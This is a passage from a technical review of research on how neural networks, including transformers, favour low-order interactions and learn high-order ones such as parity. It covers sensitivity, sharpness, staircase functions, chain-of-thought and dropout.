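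High orders can still hold a fair share of the total weight, because the number of terms of order k grows like nᵏ/k!, which offsets much of the shrinkage. A related kernel describes the random function that a wide network computes before training. If that kernel were also eᵃ, the network would have on average 37% of its weight in the constant term, 37% at order 1, 18% at order 2 and 6% at order 3. The mean order, excluding the constant term, would be about 1.6, between the two values that Hahn and colleagues measured for untrained networks.

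Limited data makes high-order functions even harder to learn. 576 inputs have about 500 billion parities of order 5, while ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, has about 15 million images. Yang and Salman argue that data sets of this size are too small even to detect the kernel's smaller eigenvalues.

The theory is exact only for infinitely wide networks. A network of ordinary width can change its internal features during training, and a fixed kernel doesn't capture this.

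### The preference depends on the network's design

Yang and Salman also repeated an experiment by Valle-Pérez and colleagues. They drew 10,000 small networks with random weights, rounded each network's output to +1 or −1, and recorded which function of seven bits it computed. Although there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, one of them turned up in more than 10% of the samples when the networks used the ReLU activation function. When the networks had larger weights and used erf, a smooth S-shaped activation function, no function turned up twice.

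The kernel explains both results. In the ReLU networks, the constant term accounted for more than 80% of the variance across random networks, so a typical sample gave nearly the same output for every input. This is a very narrow kind of simplicity, and we can infer little from it about the order of the non-constant terms. In a 32-layer erf network with the larger weights, the eigenvalues were equal for all odd orders and zero for all even ones. By my calculation, its random functions have a mean order of 3.5, about the same as a function picked at random from all functions of seven bits, so the preference for low order had disappeared.

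Yang and Salman prove that a weak version of the preference always holds for fully connected networks. The eigenvalues never increase from one even order to the next, or from one odd order to the next. Equal eigenvalues also meet this condition, so a network can satisfy it with no real preference. Yang and Salman also trained ReLU networks of different depths on polynomials of different orders. The depth that gave the lowest error rose with the order, and making the network deeper than that increased the error.

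*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) studied untrained networks with random weights to separate the effect of architecture from that of gradient descent. The networks took two continuous inputs, and the study measured the frequency, polynomial order and compressibility of their outputs. The three measures rose and fell together across architectures. ReLU networks produced simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With TanH, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in a layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised complexity.

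These experiments are good evidence about frequency but only indirect evidence about interaction order. A function of two inputs cannot have an interaction above order 2, and the polynomial order that Teney and colleagues measured also counts powers of a single input. Their measures agreed closely with each other but need not agree for other functions, as the parity of 20 bits shows.

The effects of a network's design persisted after training. On a task of adding whole numbers and taking the remainder, ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples when the correct output varied rapidly. Some networks with other activation functions succeeded once Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of their activations. In another experiment, each label matched both a handwritten digit and a band of colour beside it. Networks that started with a strong preference for simple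 functions relied on the colour, while those with an intermediate preference were best at recognising the digit.

Chiang and colleagues had earlier picked weights at random until a network happened to fit its training data. The resulting networks performed well on new data without any gradient descent. Teney and colleagues could not reproduce this with a network they had designed to have no preference among frequencies, which suggests that the original networks performed well because of their design. Teney and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent has no effect of its own.

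A language model's design also biases it toward simple outputs, even before training. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from versions of GPT-2 with random weights, and the sequences were relatively easy to compress. Replacing the usual activation function with TanH or sine made the sequences more complex, while ReLU made them simpler.

### Untrained and trained transformers have low sensitivity

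Most work on transformers, the design behind current language models, measures average sensitivity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The paper divides average sensitivity by the number of inputs, which gives the chance that flipping one random bit changes the output. For a random function, this chance is about one half.

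When Bhattamishra and colleagues drew the weights uniformly from a wide range, most transformers had a sensitivity close to zero, and LSTMs were often much more sensitive. With the smaller random weights that people use in practice, both designs had low sensitivity, though transformers were still less sensitive than LSTMs. They cite evidence from Mingard and colleagues (2021) that, across several designs, the functions found by training resemble those found by sampling random weights until they fit the data. If this holds for transformers, their initial bias toward low-sensitivity functions should carry over to trained models.

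They then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. Sensitivity rose during training for both, but once the networks had fitted every label, the transformers were less sensitive than the LSTMs. Sensitivity also rose during training on two collections of film reviews, but there the transformers did not consistently end up less sensitive. The difference in final sensitivity may therefore be specific to artificial data.

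A function can have low average sensitivity and still have high order. Average sensitivity is mean order times variance, so it can be low because the output is nearly constant. Take a conjunction of 20 bits that gives −1 when all 20 have the required values and +1 otherwise. Its average sensitivity is about 0.00004, because almost no flip changes the output. But its variance is also tiny, so its mean order is 10, about the same as that of a random function of 20 bits. A network with a strong preference for low sensitivity could still compute this conjunction.

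### Sensitive functions need finely balanced weights

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute the low sensitivity of transformers to how they combine inputs (this is Michael Hahn, not the Hahn who measured mean order). Attention takes weighted averages over positions in the text. If the output depends on all n bits, each bit typically gets a weight of about 1/n, so flipping one bit barely changes the average. To compute parity, the network has to amplify this change until it reverses the output.

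Layer normalisation can provide the amplification, because it divides activations by their standard deviation. Suppose a text has 1,000 bits and flipping one changes an average by 0.002. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the change becomes 2, which is enough to reverse an output. But the activations must nearly cancel for the standard deviation to be that small. If a slight change to the weights raises the standard deviation to 0.1, the same flip changes the result by only 0.02.

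A transformer that computes a sensitive function therefore sits in a sharp minimum, meaning that its error is low but small changes to its weights raise the error steeply. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness as the average squared change in output after a small random change to the weights. For outputs of +1 and −1, they prove that

sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity)/n − a term that shrinks rapidly with the network's width

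The bound holds in the limit of long inputs, however small the change to the weights. Parity has average sensitivity n, so its bound is close to 1, which is the squared change if the network lost all information about the answer and output 0 for every input. The average sensitivity of majority grows only like √n, and a function that returns the first bit always has average sensitivity 1, so the bound goes to zero for both.

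Experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits fit this account. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with input length. For majority and the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and changed little. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of a random function of ten bits, then recorded their outputs on all 1,024 inputs. The completed functions formed by these outputs were less sensitive than the original ones, especially when the training set was small. New transformers trained on the completed functions had flatter minima.

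Hahn and Rofin prove that solutions for sensitive functions lie in sharp parts of the error surface, but they don't prove that gradient descent fails to find them. They also point out that the relationship between sharpness and performance on real data is not straightforward.

### Functions with zero volume

Hahn and Rofin average sensitivity over all inputs. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, instead count insensitive inputs, for which no single flip changes the output. They consider a transformer with L layers and width D (the number of activations at each position). If its weights are random, they prove that with probability 1 it has at least

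n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

insensitive inputs of length n, for all sufficiently large n. Weights that compute a function with fewer insensitive inputs at every length therefore occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. Parity has no insensitive inputs at all, so it falls in this group.

The zero volume comes from requiring one set of weights to work for arbitrarily long inputs. At any fixed length, a solution that gives clear answers usually still works after a small enough change to its weights, so the working weights around it have nonzero volume. So the theorem alone doesn't show that parity is unlearnable for inputs of, say, 50 bits.

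The theorem also covers the function that returns the first bit. Flipping that bit always changes the output, so every input is sensitive, although the average sensitivity is only 1. Yet when Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on this function with inputs of length 100, all of the models learned it perfectly. The researchers call this mismatch a crucial limitation of their analysis, since the theorem may take effect only at lengths greater than those in real applications.

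For a network with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, as in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, a rough calculation puts the exponent at about 59. At an input length of 500, the formula gives more insensitive inputs than there are inputs in total, so the theorem cannot take effect until the length exceeds about 530. The actual threshold could be much higher.

Their main theorem also leaves out a small constant that practical transformers add during layer normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this constant included, any given transformer fails on every non-constant function once the inputs are long enough. Real transformers compute useful functions at ordinary input lengths, so neither result can describe their behaviour there.

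The number of insensitive inputs is also a different property from order. The theorem excludes the first-bit function, which has order 1, but not the conjunction of all n bits, which has order n and is insensitive almost everywhere. The theorem therefore helps explain why transformers struggle with parity, but is not evidence that they avoid high-order functions in general.

### What a network does on inputs it never saw

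A preference for low order matters most when several functions fit the training data. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, tested this by holding one bit at +1 during training. If x₂ is always +1, then x₁ and x₁x₂ have the same value on every training example. Their low-degree hypothesis is that the network will learn x₁.

The hypothesis predicts the size of the error once x₂ is free to vary. Suppose the correct function contains the term c·x₁x₂ and the network learns c·x₁ instead. The difference is zero when x₂ = +1 and ±2c when x₂ = −1, so its average square is 2c². Abbe and colleagues define the error as half the average square, which here is c². The total error over all affected terms is the sum of the squared coefficients of every set that contains x₂. This sum is the influence of x₂, which is its share of the average sensitivity.

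They tested the prediction on a function of 11 bits. The first three bits point to a position among the other eight, and the answer is the majority of up to three bits starting at that position. They held each of the eight bits fixed in turn and repeated every experiment 40 times. The error closely matched the fixed bit's influence for a fully connected network and a transformer. For MLP-Mixer, the error followed the same pattern but with an offset. With the sixth bit fixed at +1, MLP-Mixer gave about equal weight to the constant term and to x₆, which were indistinguishable during training.

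Abbe and colleagues use a smaller function to show that preferring low order and preferring a short description can lead to different answers. The label is x₂x₃ if x₁ = +1, and x₃x₄ if x₁ = −1. The full rule is short: x₁ determines which pair of neighbouring bits to multiply. If x₂ is always +1 in training, the low-order solution is x₃ when x₁ = +1 and x₃x₄ otherwise. This solution loses the rule's symmetry, arguably takes longer to describe, and is wrong whenever x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1. A learner that preferred the shorter rule could get those cases right.

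*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) extends the hypothesis to other gaps in the data. Among all functions that fit the training examples, the paper's "min-degree interpolator" is the only one with the least weight at the highest order, then the least at the next order down, and so on.

Their example is a majority vote among three voters in which the first two never both vote −1 in the training data. On these data (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always zero, so x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Substituting this into the expansion of the majority removes the order-3 term and gives

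½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)

This function matches the majority on every training example. But if the first two voters choose −1 and the third chooses +1, it gives +1, so the third voter overrules the other two.

This example also shows that a preference for low degree is different from a preference for low sensitivity. The new function has a lower degree than the majority (2 instead of 3) but a higher average sensitivity (2.5 instead of 1.5). If we round its outputs to +1 or −1, its average sensitivity falls to 1.25. Hahn and Rofin use their theorem to help explain the low-degree results, since average sensitivity summarises the weight at each order. This reasoning works for functions with a large share of their weight at very high orders, but it does not predict which of two fairly simple functions a network will learn.

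Abbe and colleagues prove that training leads to the min-degree interpolator for certain simplified models, including some linear networks. The evidence for transformers is experimental, and Hahn and Rofin note that it came from three example functions. Abbe and colleagues also found that very large learning rates and some other designs left more weight at high orders. The preference could also weaken when the target depended on many inputs or when a transformer used causal masking, which stops each position from using later ones.

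### What this predicts for a large trained model

These results predict that most of the variance in a large transformer's output on random inputs will be at orders far below the number of inputs. They also make it unlikely that a single pass through the model computes anything like the parity of a long text. Where the training data leave a gap, the model will probably fill it with a fairly low-order rule, which may be wrong.

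These explanations don't predict how low the orders will be. Hahn and Rofin's bound depends on average sensitivity divided by input length, so "low" in their theory is relative to that length. On a text of 100,000 tokens, a function with an average sensitivity of 1,000 would give a bound of at most 0.01. The bound would barely penalise such a function, although an auditor could not list interactions among 1,000 tokens.

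Models that generate text usually use causal masking, but Hahn and Rofin's theorem and Kövér and colleagues' experiments and proofs concern transformers without it. Hahn and Rofin say it is still an open question whether models with causal masking face different limits. Most of the theories also assume that all inputs are equally likely, which is far from true of text.

Models can also avoid the difficulty by working in steps. To find the parity of a long string, a model can write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step combines the previous answer with one new bit, so the step has order 2 in those variables. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way, and its minima stayed flat even at lengths of about 300. A model that writes out its reasoning could therefore compute a very high-order function of the original text through a chain of low-order steps.

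A preference for low order makes high-order functions harder to learn, but not impossible, even without intermediate steps. Some of Hahn and Rofin's transformers learned to compute the parity of 25 bits in a single pass. Their error dropped suddenly during training, just as sharpness rose.

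## How do networks come to learn high-order interactions anyway?

How hard a high-order term is to learn depends mostly on which other terms the target contains. If the target also has lower-order terms on the same inputs, the network can build up to the high-order term one input at a time. Without them, training provides almost no signal until the network already uses nearly all the inputs involved.

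### Staircase functions

*The staircase property* (2021) uses the name "staircase" for functions like x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term after the first is the previous term multiplied by one new input.

A toy model shows why this helps. Suppose a model has three adjustable numbers a, b and c, all starting at 0.01, and outputs

a·x₁ + ab·x₁x₂ + abc·x₁x₂x₃

It matches the target when all three equal 1. Different parities are uncorrelated, so half the mean squared error is

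½[(1 − a)² + (1 − ab)² + (1 − abc)²]

Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to the slope of this error. At the start, the slope is about 1 for a, 0.01 for b and 0.0001 for c, so a rises first. As a approaches 1, the slope for b rises to nearly 1, so b starts to grow faster. Once b has grown too, the slope for c also rises to nearly 1, and c follows.

Now suppose the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone and the model outputs abc·x₁x₂x₃. All three slopes start at 0.0001 and grow only as a, b and c grow. If a slope of 1 moves a number by 1 in one unit of time, learning takes about 100 units, compared with a handful for the staircase. Learning a parity of ten inputs takes about 10¹⁵ units, while a ten-term staircase takes a few dozen at most.

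The toy model starts with the right products built in. A real network also has to find which inputs to combine, and the staircase helps with this too. With 100 inputs, the network can find x₁ from that input's own effect on the output, then look for the best partner among the other 99, and so on. Ten steps involve 955 comparisons, whereas a lone parity of ten inputs could be on any of 17 trillion sets.

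In the experiments in *The staircase property*, networks learned the terms of staircase functions in order, simple terms first. The same happened with Gaussian inputs and with biased bits that were +1 three quarters of the time. Biased bits also make a parity on its own easier to find, because it then correlates with each of its inputs. With that bias, the correlation is 0.22 for a parity of three bits but only 0.0017 for a parity of ten.

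A conjunction has a staircase structure, so its lower-order terms give training a signal at every stage. For ten fair bits, however, each coefficient is only 1/1,024, so the signal is weak.

Staircase learning could explain why Butler and colleagues found so few isolated high-order terms in trained models. But conjunctions would produce the same pattern no matter how the network learned them.

### The cost of an isolated parity

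Knowing any nine of the ten inputs to a parity doesn't help predict it, so a network that has learned to use only nine of them predicts no better than one that uses none.

We can quantify this for statistical-query algorithms, which can only query the average of some quantity over the data. Each answer is accurate to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent on large batches works much like this, because each update is an average of gradients.

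Suppose the label y is the parity of an unknown set S of k inputs out of n. A query asks for the average of a quantity between −1 and 1 that depends on x and y. Since y is +1 or −1, we can write any such quantity as g(x) + y·h(x), and its average is

average of g + ĥ(S)

The first part is the same for every S. By Parseval's identity, the squared coefficients of h add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² sets have a coefficient of size τ or more. For all other sets, the average of g is an acceptable answer, and it gives no information about S. Each query can therefore rule out at most 1/τ² candidates, so finding S takes about

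τ² · C(n,k)

queries. With a tolerance of 0.01, finding ten inputs among 100 takes about 1.7 billion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general result for parities of any size: a statistical-query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

The difficulty comes from using averages. If we write the bits as 0 and 1, each label is the sum of the hidden inputs modulo 2, so each example gives a linear equation. Gaussian elimination can usually identify a parity among 100 inputs from slightly more than 100 examples, whatever the parity's order.

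Gaussian elimination fails when some labels are wrong, because it combines many equations and their errors accumulate. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm finds a noisy parity of k of n inputs in time n^o(k), where the exponent grows more slowly than k. Researchers conjecture that no such algorithm exists, but the main evidence is that nobody has found one.

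That kind of evidence failed for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many hardness arguments assumed. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted it. The statistical-query bound is a theorem about a class of algorithms and does not depend on the hypothesis. The conjecture about noisy sparse parity is a separate assumption, and the refutation doesn't settle it either way.

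Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, extended the range of noise levels and sample sizes that fast algorithms can handle in noisy k-XOR, a problem related to sparse parity. Each example in noisy k-XOR involves only k inputs, but the hidden set can be any size. In sparse parity the hidden set has k members, as *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) points out, so the new algorithm does not carry over directly.

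### Hidden progress

Networks can still learn isolated parities of a few inputs. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that several kinds of network do so in roughly the number of steps the statistical-query bound suggests. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. The paper shows that the weights move steadily towards the right inputs while the loss is still flat, so the drop is not a lucky guess at the end of a random search.

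A single neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose it adds up 101 bits and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The label is the parity of a set S of four of the bits. Raising the weight on xᵢ changes the output by xᵢ whenever the neuron is active, so the first gradient for that weight is

average of χ_S(x) · xᵢ · (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not)

Multiplying χ_S by xᵢ removes i from S if it is there and adds it if not. The gradient is therefore a Fourier coefficient of the neuron's on-off state, of order 3 for the four relevant inputs and order 5 for the others. The on-off state is a majority vote, whose coefficients shrink with order, so the gradients are about 0.0004 for relevant inputs and 0.000012 for irrelevant ones, a ratio of 32 to 1.

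Even the larger gradient is so small that distinguishing it from sampling error takes about 3 million examples, which is similar to the number of possible sets of four, about 4 million. Over many steps, the relevant weights still grow larger than the others. The loss hardly changes meanwhile, because the output begins to match the label only when all four weights have grown. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network is not learning a high-order term.

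### Cloned text

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, tested whether transformers also learn low-order interactions in real text before high-order ones. They made "clones" of text collections, artificial texts that keep interactions among words only up to a chosen order.

To make a clone, they first trained a special transformer to fill in a missing word. Its attention weights don't depend on the text, and it squares its activations between layers. With one layer, the score for each candidate word is a sum of separate contributions from the other words, so it captures interactions between the missing word and one other. The squaring multiplies contributions in pairs, so a second layer can bring in two other words jointly, and each further layer doubles that number. A model with n layers can capture interactions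 among at most

2^(n−1) + 1

words. That is 3 words for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six. The extra 1 is the missing word itself, so as a function of the visible words the score has order at most 2^(n−1).

They first tested these models on artificial sequences of 20 symbols with interactions of up to order 4. A one-layer model matched the best second-order approximation, a two-layer model matched the best third-order one, and a three-layer model recovered the full pattern. The three-layer model learned in stages, and its loss plateaued near the second-order value and again near the third-order value. Its last layer's weights changed first, then the middle layer's, then the first layer's.

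Their analysis of a two-layer version explains this sequence. The gradient for the first layer contains the second layer's weights as a factor, so the first layer can learn little until those weights have grown. In the same way, c in the toy model could change little until a and b had grown.

To make clones of real text, Rende and colleagues repeatedly replaced words in passages with words the special transformer suggested. The order-3 clone of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, includes the line "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer on the original text and measured its loss on each clone throughout training.

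On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the loss fell at about the same rate on every clone for the first 20 epochs. It levelled off at about 60 epochs on the low-order clones but kept falling on the high-order clone. On TinyStories, the loss changed little after 10,000 steps for the order-3 clone and after 30,000 for the order-9 clone, but was still falling at 100,000 for the order-33 clone. A small GPT-style model, trained to predict the next word, stopped improving on low-order clones within 500 steps but kept improving on higher-order ones.

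The artificial sequences are cleaner evidence because their true orders are known. The text clones differ in more than order. The deeper models that produced the high-order clones also fit the original text better, so those clones resemble real writing more closely. A transformer that keeps improving on real text would probably improve longest on the most realistic clone, whatever the reason for its improvement. Rende and colleagues also acknowledge that their sampling may leave traces of the original text in the clones. Finally, 33 is the highest order the six-layer model could capture, so the result does not show that text contains useful interactions of that order.

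### Two phases of training

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, measured interactions inside networks during training. They used AND and OR interactions, with ten randomly chosen patches of each image as the parts, and gave similar treatment to film reviews and three-dimensional shapes. They found two phases:

1. Before training, most of the interaction strength is at middle orders. In the first phase, middle and high orders shrink and low orders grow.
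2. In the second phase, the networks gradually learn interactions of higher and higher order. This phase begins at about the time when the gap between training loss and test loss starts to widen.

The starting point seems to contradict the low mean order of untrained networks because the two measures differ. Dividends magnify small irregularities at high orders, and there are more sets of middle size than of any other. If a model's outputs on the masked versions of ten parts were independent noise, the total strength of its dividends would peak at order 6, at about 120 times the strength at order 1. This measure therefore gives strong middle orders even for an output with no structure. In the first phase, the network may largely be replacing that disorder with something useful.

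To explain the second phase, Ren and colleagues treat training as a regression in which the noise gradually falls, and assume that noise affects high orders more. For a single interaction of order k that doesn't overlap with others, their solution simplifies to a learned share of

1 / (1 + 4ᵏσ²)

where σ² is the noise level. At σ² = 0.001, the network has learned 98% of an order-2 interaction, 49% of an order-5 one and under 2% of an order-8 one. When the noise falls to 0.00001, the order-5 share rises to 99% and the order-8 share to 60%.

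The theory matches the measured distributions well, but this is a weaker test than it seems. The theory takes the interactions of the fully trained network as given, and Ren and colleagues choose the noise level at each epoch to get the best match. The theory can explain why low-order interactions appear first, but it doesn't predict when each order will appear.

Earlier work gives some support for the assumption about noise. In *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) added small random changes to the inputs of image and tabular networks and found that the variance of an interaction's effect grew roughly exponentially with its order. Part of that growth probably comes from dividends amplifying noise.

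Ren and colleagues interpret the second phase as a move towards overfitting. The timing fits, but the gap between training and test loss can widen while both are falling, as long as training loss falls faster. In the cloned-text experiments, the transformer's loss on the high-order clones kept falling late in training although it had never trained on them, so what it learned late was at least partly general. A rise in order can come from memorising examples or from learning a real pattern that involves many inputs, and we can't tell which from the distribution of orders alone.

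### Learning from noisy inputs

Errors in the training inputs can prevent any learner from finding a high-order pattern. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on bit strings in which each bit was flipped with probability p, while the labels came from the original strings. They then tested the models on clean strings.

Averaging over these flips multiplies a Fourier coefficient of order k by (1 − 2p)ᵏ. If one bit in ten is flipped, an order-2 term keeps 64% of its size and an order-10 term keeps 11%. The best guess from a noisy string is the sign of this shrunken function, which may be quite different from the sign of the original.

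For example, suppose the label is "yes" only when three particular bits are all 1. If each bit has a 21% chance of being wrong, then when all three appear as 1, the chance that they really are is 0.79³, or 49%. The best guess is then "no" for every string, so a learner that minimises its error on the noisy data will learn a constant instead of the conjunction. At an error rate of 20%, the chance is 0.8³, or 51%, and the conjunction is still the best rule.

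Parity does not have this problem because it has only one term, which noise shrinks without changing its sign, so the parity itself remains the best guess. For the majority of an odd number of bits, the best guess also remains the majority itself. Transformers learned both functions from noisy inputs. On majorities of three or five bits, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs at moderate noise levels. On the parity of 4 bits out of 20, only transformers succeeded.

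The networks usually failed to recover random functions of five to eight bits, although their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible across 3,200 such functions. These failures are not clear evidence of a bias, because the best rule for the noisy data was usually simpler than the original function and more accurate on that data.

To separate the two, Peters and colleagues built a function that is almost as accurate on noisy data as a much less sensitive one. Transformers learned the less sensitive function, which suggests that their preference for low sensitivity matters. LSTMs also failed to learn the original function, but they memorised the training data instead. When the researchers added a reward for high sensitivity to the training loss, transformers could learn the original function, though only for a narrow range of reward sizes. (The paper's abstract describes the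 term as a penalty on high sensitivity, which is the reverse.) The reward mostly failed for the majority function on four bits with 32% of bits flipped, where the simpler function was much more accurate on the noisy data.

These noise rates are high, and errors in real text are not independent flips, as Peters and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments show that a network can perform well on noisy data without learning the underlying rule, but they don't show how often this happens in language models.

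### Low-order steps, high-order results

A network can also build a high-order interaction from a chain of low-order steps, as in the earlier example of a model that writes down a running parity. Each step combines the parity so far with the next bit, so 100 bits take 99 steps of order 2, and the final answer has order 100 in the original bits.

Layers can multiply 100 bits together faster by working on pairs in parallel. The first layer leaves 50 values, the next leaves 25, then 13, and one value remains after seven layers. In general, if each of L layers computes functions of order at most d in the previous layer's values, the output can have order up to d^L, or the number of inputs if that is smaller. With order 2 per layer and 32 layers, the limit is over 4 billion. Depth therefore places no practical limit on the order a large transformer can represent, although training may not find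 a high-order solution.

Composition can also lower the order, since multiplying x₁x₂ by x₂ gives back x₁. We can't work out the order of a composed function from the orders of its steps, or the other way round.

Zhang and colleagues propose a measure called realization degree, which adds up the degrees of the steps in a computation. Computing the parity of 100 bits in one step scores 100, while computing it in 99 separate steps scores at least 198. By this measure the single step is simpler, and they prove that this is always so for a single task. Splitting the work into steps can score lower when many tasks share intermediate results. The measure is useful for studying shared representations, but the parity example shows that it is a poor guide to how hard a function is to learn.

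Writing out the steps makes parity much easier to learn. Hahn and Rofin's transformers had flat minima when the models wrote down each running parity. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that gradient-based training of a one-layer transformer on the parity of k inputs needs many steps if it uses only the final answer. If the training data include the intermediate parities, and the model is given the correct earlier steps each time, a single gradient update is enough. Without those correct earlier steps, training can still be efficient if extra data let the model check its intermediate results.

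The intermediate answers help because they turn one isolated parity into a series of order-2 problems, each with its own signal. Letting a model write more text does not provide that signal by itself. Suppose a model gets each of the 99 steps right with probability r, independently. Its final answer is then right with probability

½ + ½(2r − 1)⁹⁹

If r is 0.6, the final answer is indistinguishable from a coin toss, so training on final answers alone gives almost no reward for improving the steps. Even if r is 0.99, the final answer is right only 57% of the time.

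When a model writes out its reasoning, the order of each step and the order from prompt to final answer are separate quantities, and researchers need to specify which one they report. Suppose a researcher flips bits in the prompt and records the final parity. If the model writes new steps for each prompt, the answer has order 100. If the researcher keeps the original steps and reruns only the last one, the answer depends on the prompt only through x₁₀₀ and has order 1.

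This affects methods like Kang and colleagues' for generated text, which records how probable the model's original answer remains after masking. If that answer includes written reasoning, the method keeps the reasoning fixed and scores each word given the words before it. It could then report low orders for a model whose final answers depend on the prompt through very high-order interactions.

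## Can a model be made to use fewer high-order interactions, and at what cost?

Researchers have strengthened and weakened the bias toward low-order interactions in small networks by changing how they train them. Neither change helps on every task.

### Dropout as a penalty on interactions

Dropout is a common training technique that sets randomly chosen inputs or hidden units to zero at each step. Its inventors wanted to stop units from relying on particular combinations of other units. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, treat it as a penalty on interactions. If each input drops out with probability p, all k inputs to an interaction survive with probability

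(1 − p)ᵏ

A product of inputs becomes zero when any of them does, so its average size shrinks by this factor. Its contribution to the gradient shrinks in the same way, so the network learns high-order terms more slowly. With p = 0.5, a single input keeps 50% of its effect, while a fourth-order term keeps about 6%.

Dropout only partly offsets the rapid growth in the number of possible interactions, although Lengerich and colleagues argue that it cancels this growth. With 25 inputs, there are 12 times as many pairs as single inputs, but 50% dropout only halves a pair's learning rate relative to a single input's.

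To test the effect, they trained networks on 1,500 examples with 25 inputs and random labels, so everything the networks learned was spurious. They then fitted decision trees of increasing depth to the outputs to measure the strength of the effects at each order. Dropout reduced the learned effects and left a larger share of them at low orders. When they widened the hidden layers from 32 to 128 units, dropping hidden units did little to reduce these effects, but dropping inputs still reduced them. Dropout on hidden units penalises interactions among those units, and a single hidden unit can already depend on many inputs.

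Other common techniques were poor substitutes for dropout. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, had only a modest effect on interactions, and very strong weight decay made the networks output a constant. Stopping training early doesn't specifically target interactions, but it works well with dropout, which delays the learning of high-order interactions.

Dropout can reduce accuracy when the interactions are real. Demand for shared bicycles in New York depends on combinations of hour, day and week, and networks predicted it best with no dropout. In another test, Lengerich and colleagues added k extra features and a new class to a collection of news articles. The new class was the correct label only when all k features exceeded 0.5. They report that the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.125 for k = 3. This evidence is weaker, because accuracy for k = 2 and k =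 3 varied by at most two percentage points between dropout rates of 0 and 0.5, and their table marks 0.25 as the best rate for k = 3.

### Losses that target context size

Deng and colleagues, in the 2025 paper that reports the U-shaped curve, add terms to the training loss that encourage or suppress particular interactions. These terms compare the network's outputs at two levels of masking:

Δu(r₁, r₂) = average of [v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁)·v(S₁)]

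Here S₁ is a random set containing a fraction r₁ of the parts, and S₂ is a larger set that includes S₁ and contains a fraction r₂ of all the parts.

The factor r₂/r₁ cancels the separate effects of single parts. If there are no interactions and the fully masked output is zero, the average output is proportional to the number of visible parts, so Δu is zero. A set of k parts is fully visible with probability of about r₁ᵏ at the first level and r₂ᵏ at the second. Its dividend therefore has a weight in Δu of about

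r₂ᵏ − (r₂/r₁)·r₁ᵏ = r₂(r₂ᵏ⁻¹ − r₁ᵏ⁻¹)

With r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 1, this is 0 for single parts, 0.30 for pairs, 0.51 for triples and 0.96 for terms of order 10.

The encouraging loss trains the network to classify examples from Δu instead of its usual output. The suppressing loss rewards the network for being uncertain when it has only Δu to go on. Deng and colleagues compared normal training with three settings:

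- **Low:** suppress the range from 0.7 to 1.
- **Middle:** encourage the range from 0.3 to 0.7.
- **High:** suppress the range from 0 to 0.5.

These names refer to context size, not interaction order. The low setting probably reduces order too, since its weights increase with k. But it acts on contexts well outside its nominal range. For a pair with the same joint effect in every context, about 70% of the weight in Δu comes from contexts smaller than the target range. Even so, the measured curves changed in the intended direction.

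The high setting is harder to interpret because the printed formula divides by r₁, which is zero. If the term for S₁ is a constant in practice, this setting trains the network to make uncertain predictions whenever half the parts are masked, regardless of the order of the evidence.

The table shows some of the results. The loss gap is the test loss minus the training loss, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

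| Measure | Low | Normal | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss, AlexNet on CIFAR-10 | 0.093 | 0.004 | not given | 0.004 |
| Loss gap, AlexNet on CIFAR-10 | 0.384 | 0.580 | not given | 0.761 |
| Training loss, VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet | 0.226 | 0.006 | not given | 0.011 |
| Loss gap, VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet | 1.75 | 2.98 | not given | 3.35 |
| Accuracy under attack, census data | 42.4% | 38.2% | 15.9% | 7.3% |
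| Accuracy under attack, television data | 29.8% | 27.0% | 23.7% | 22.0% |

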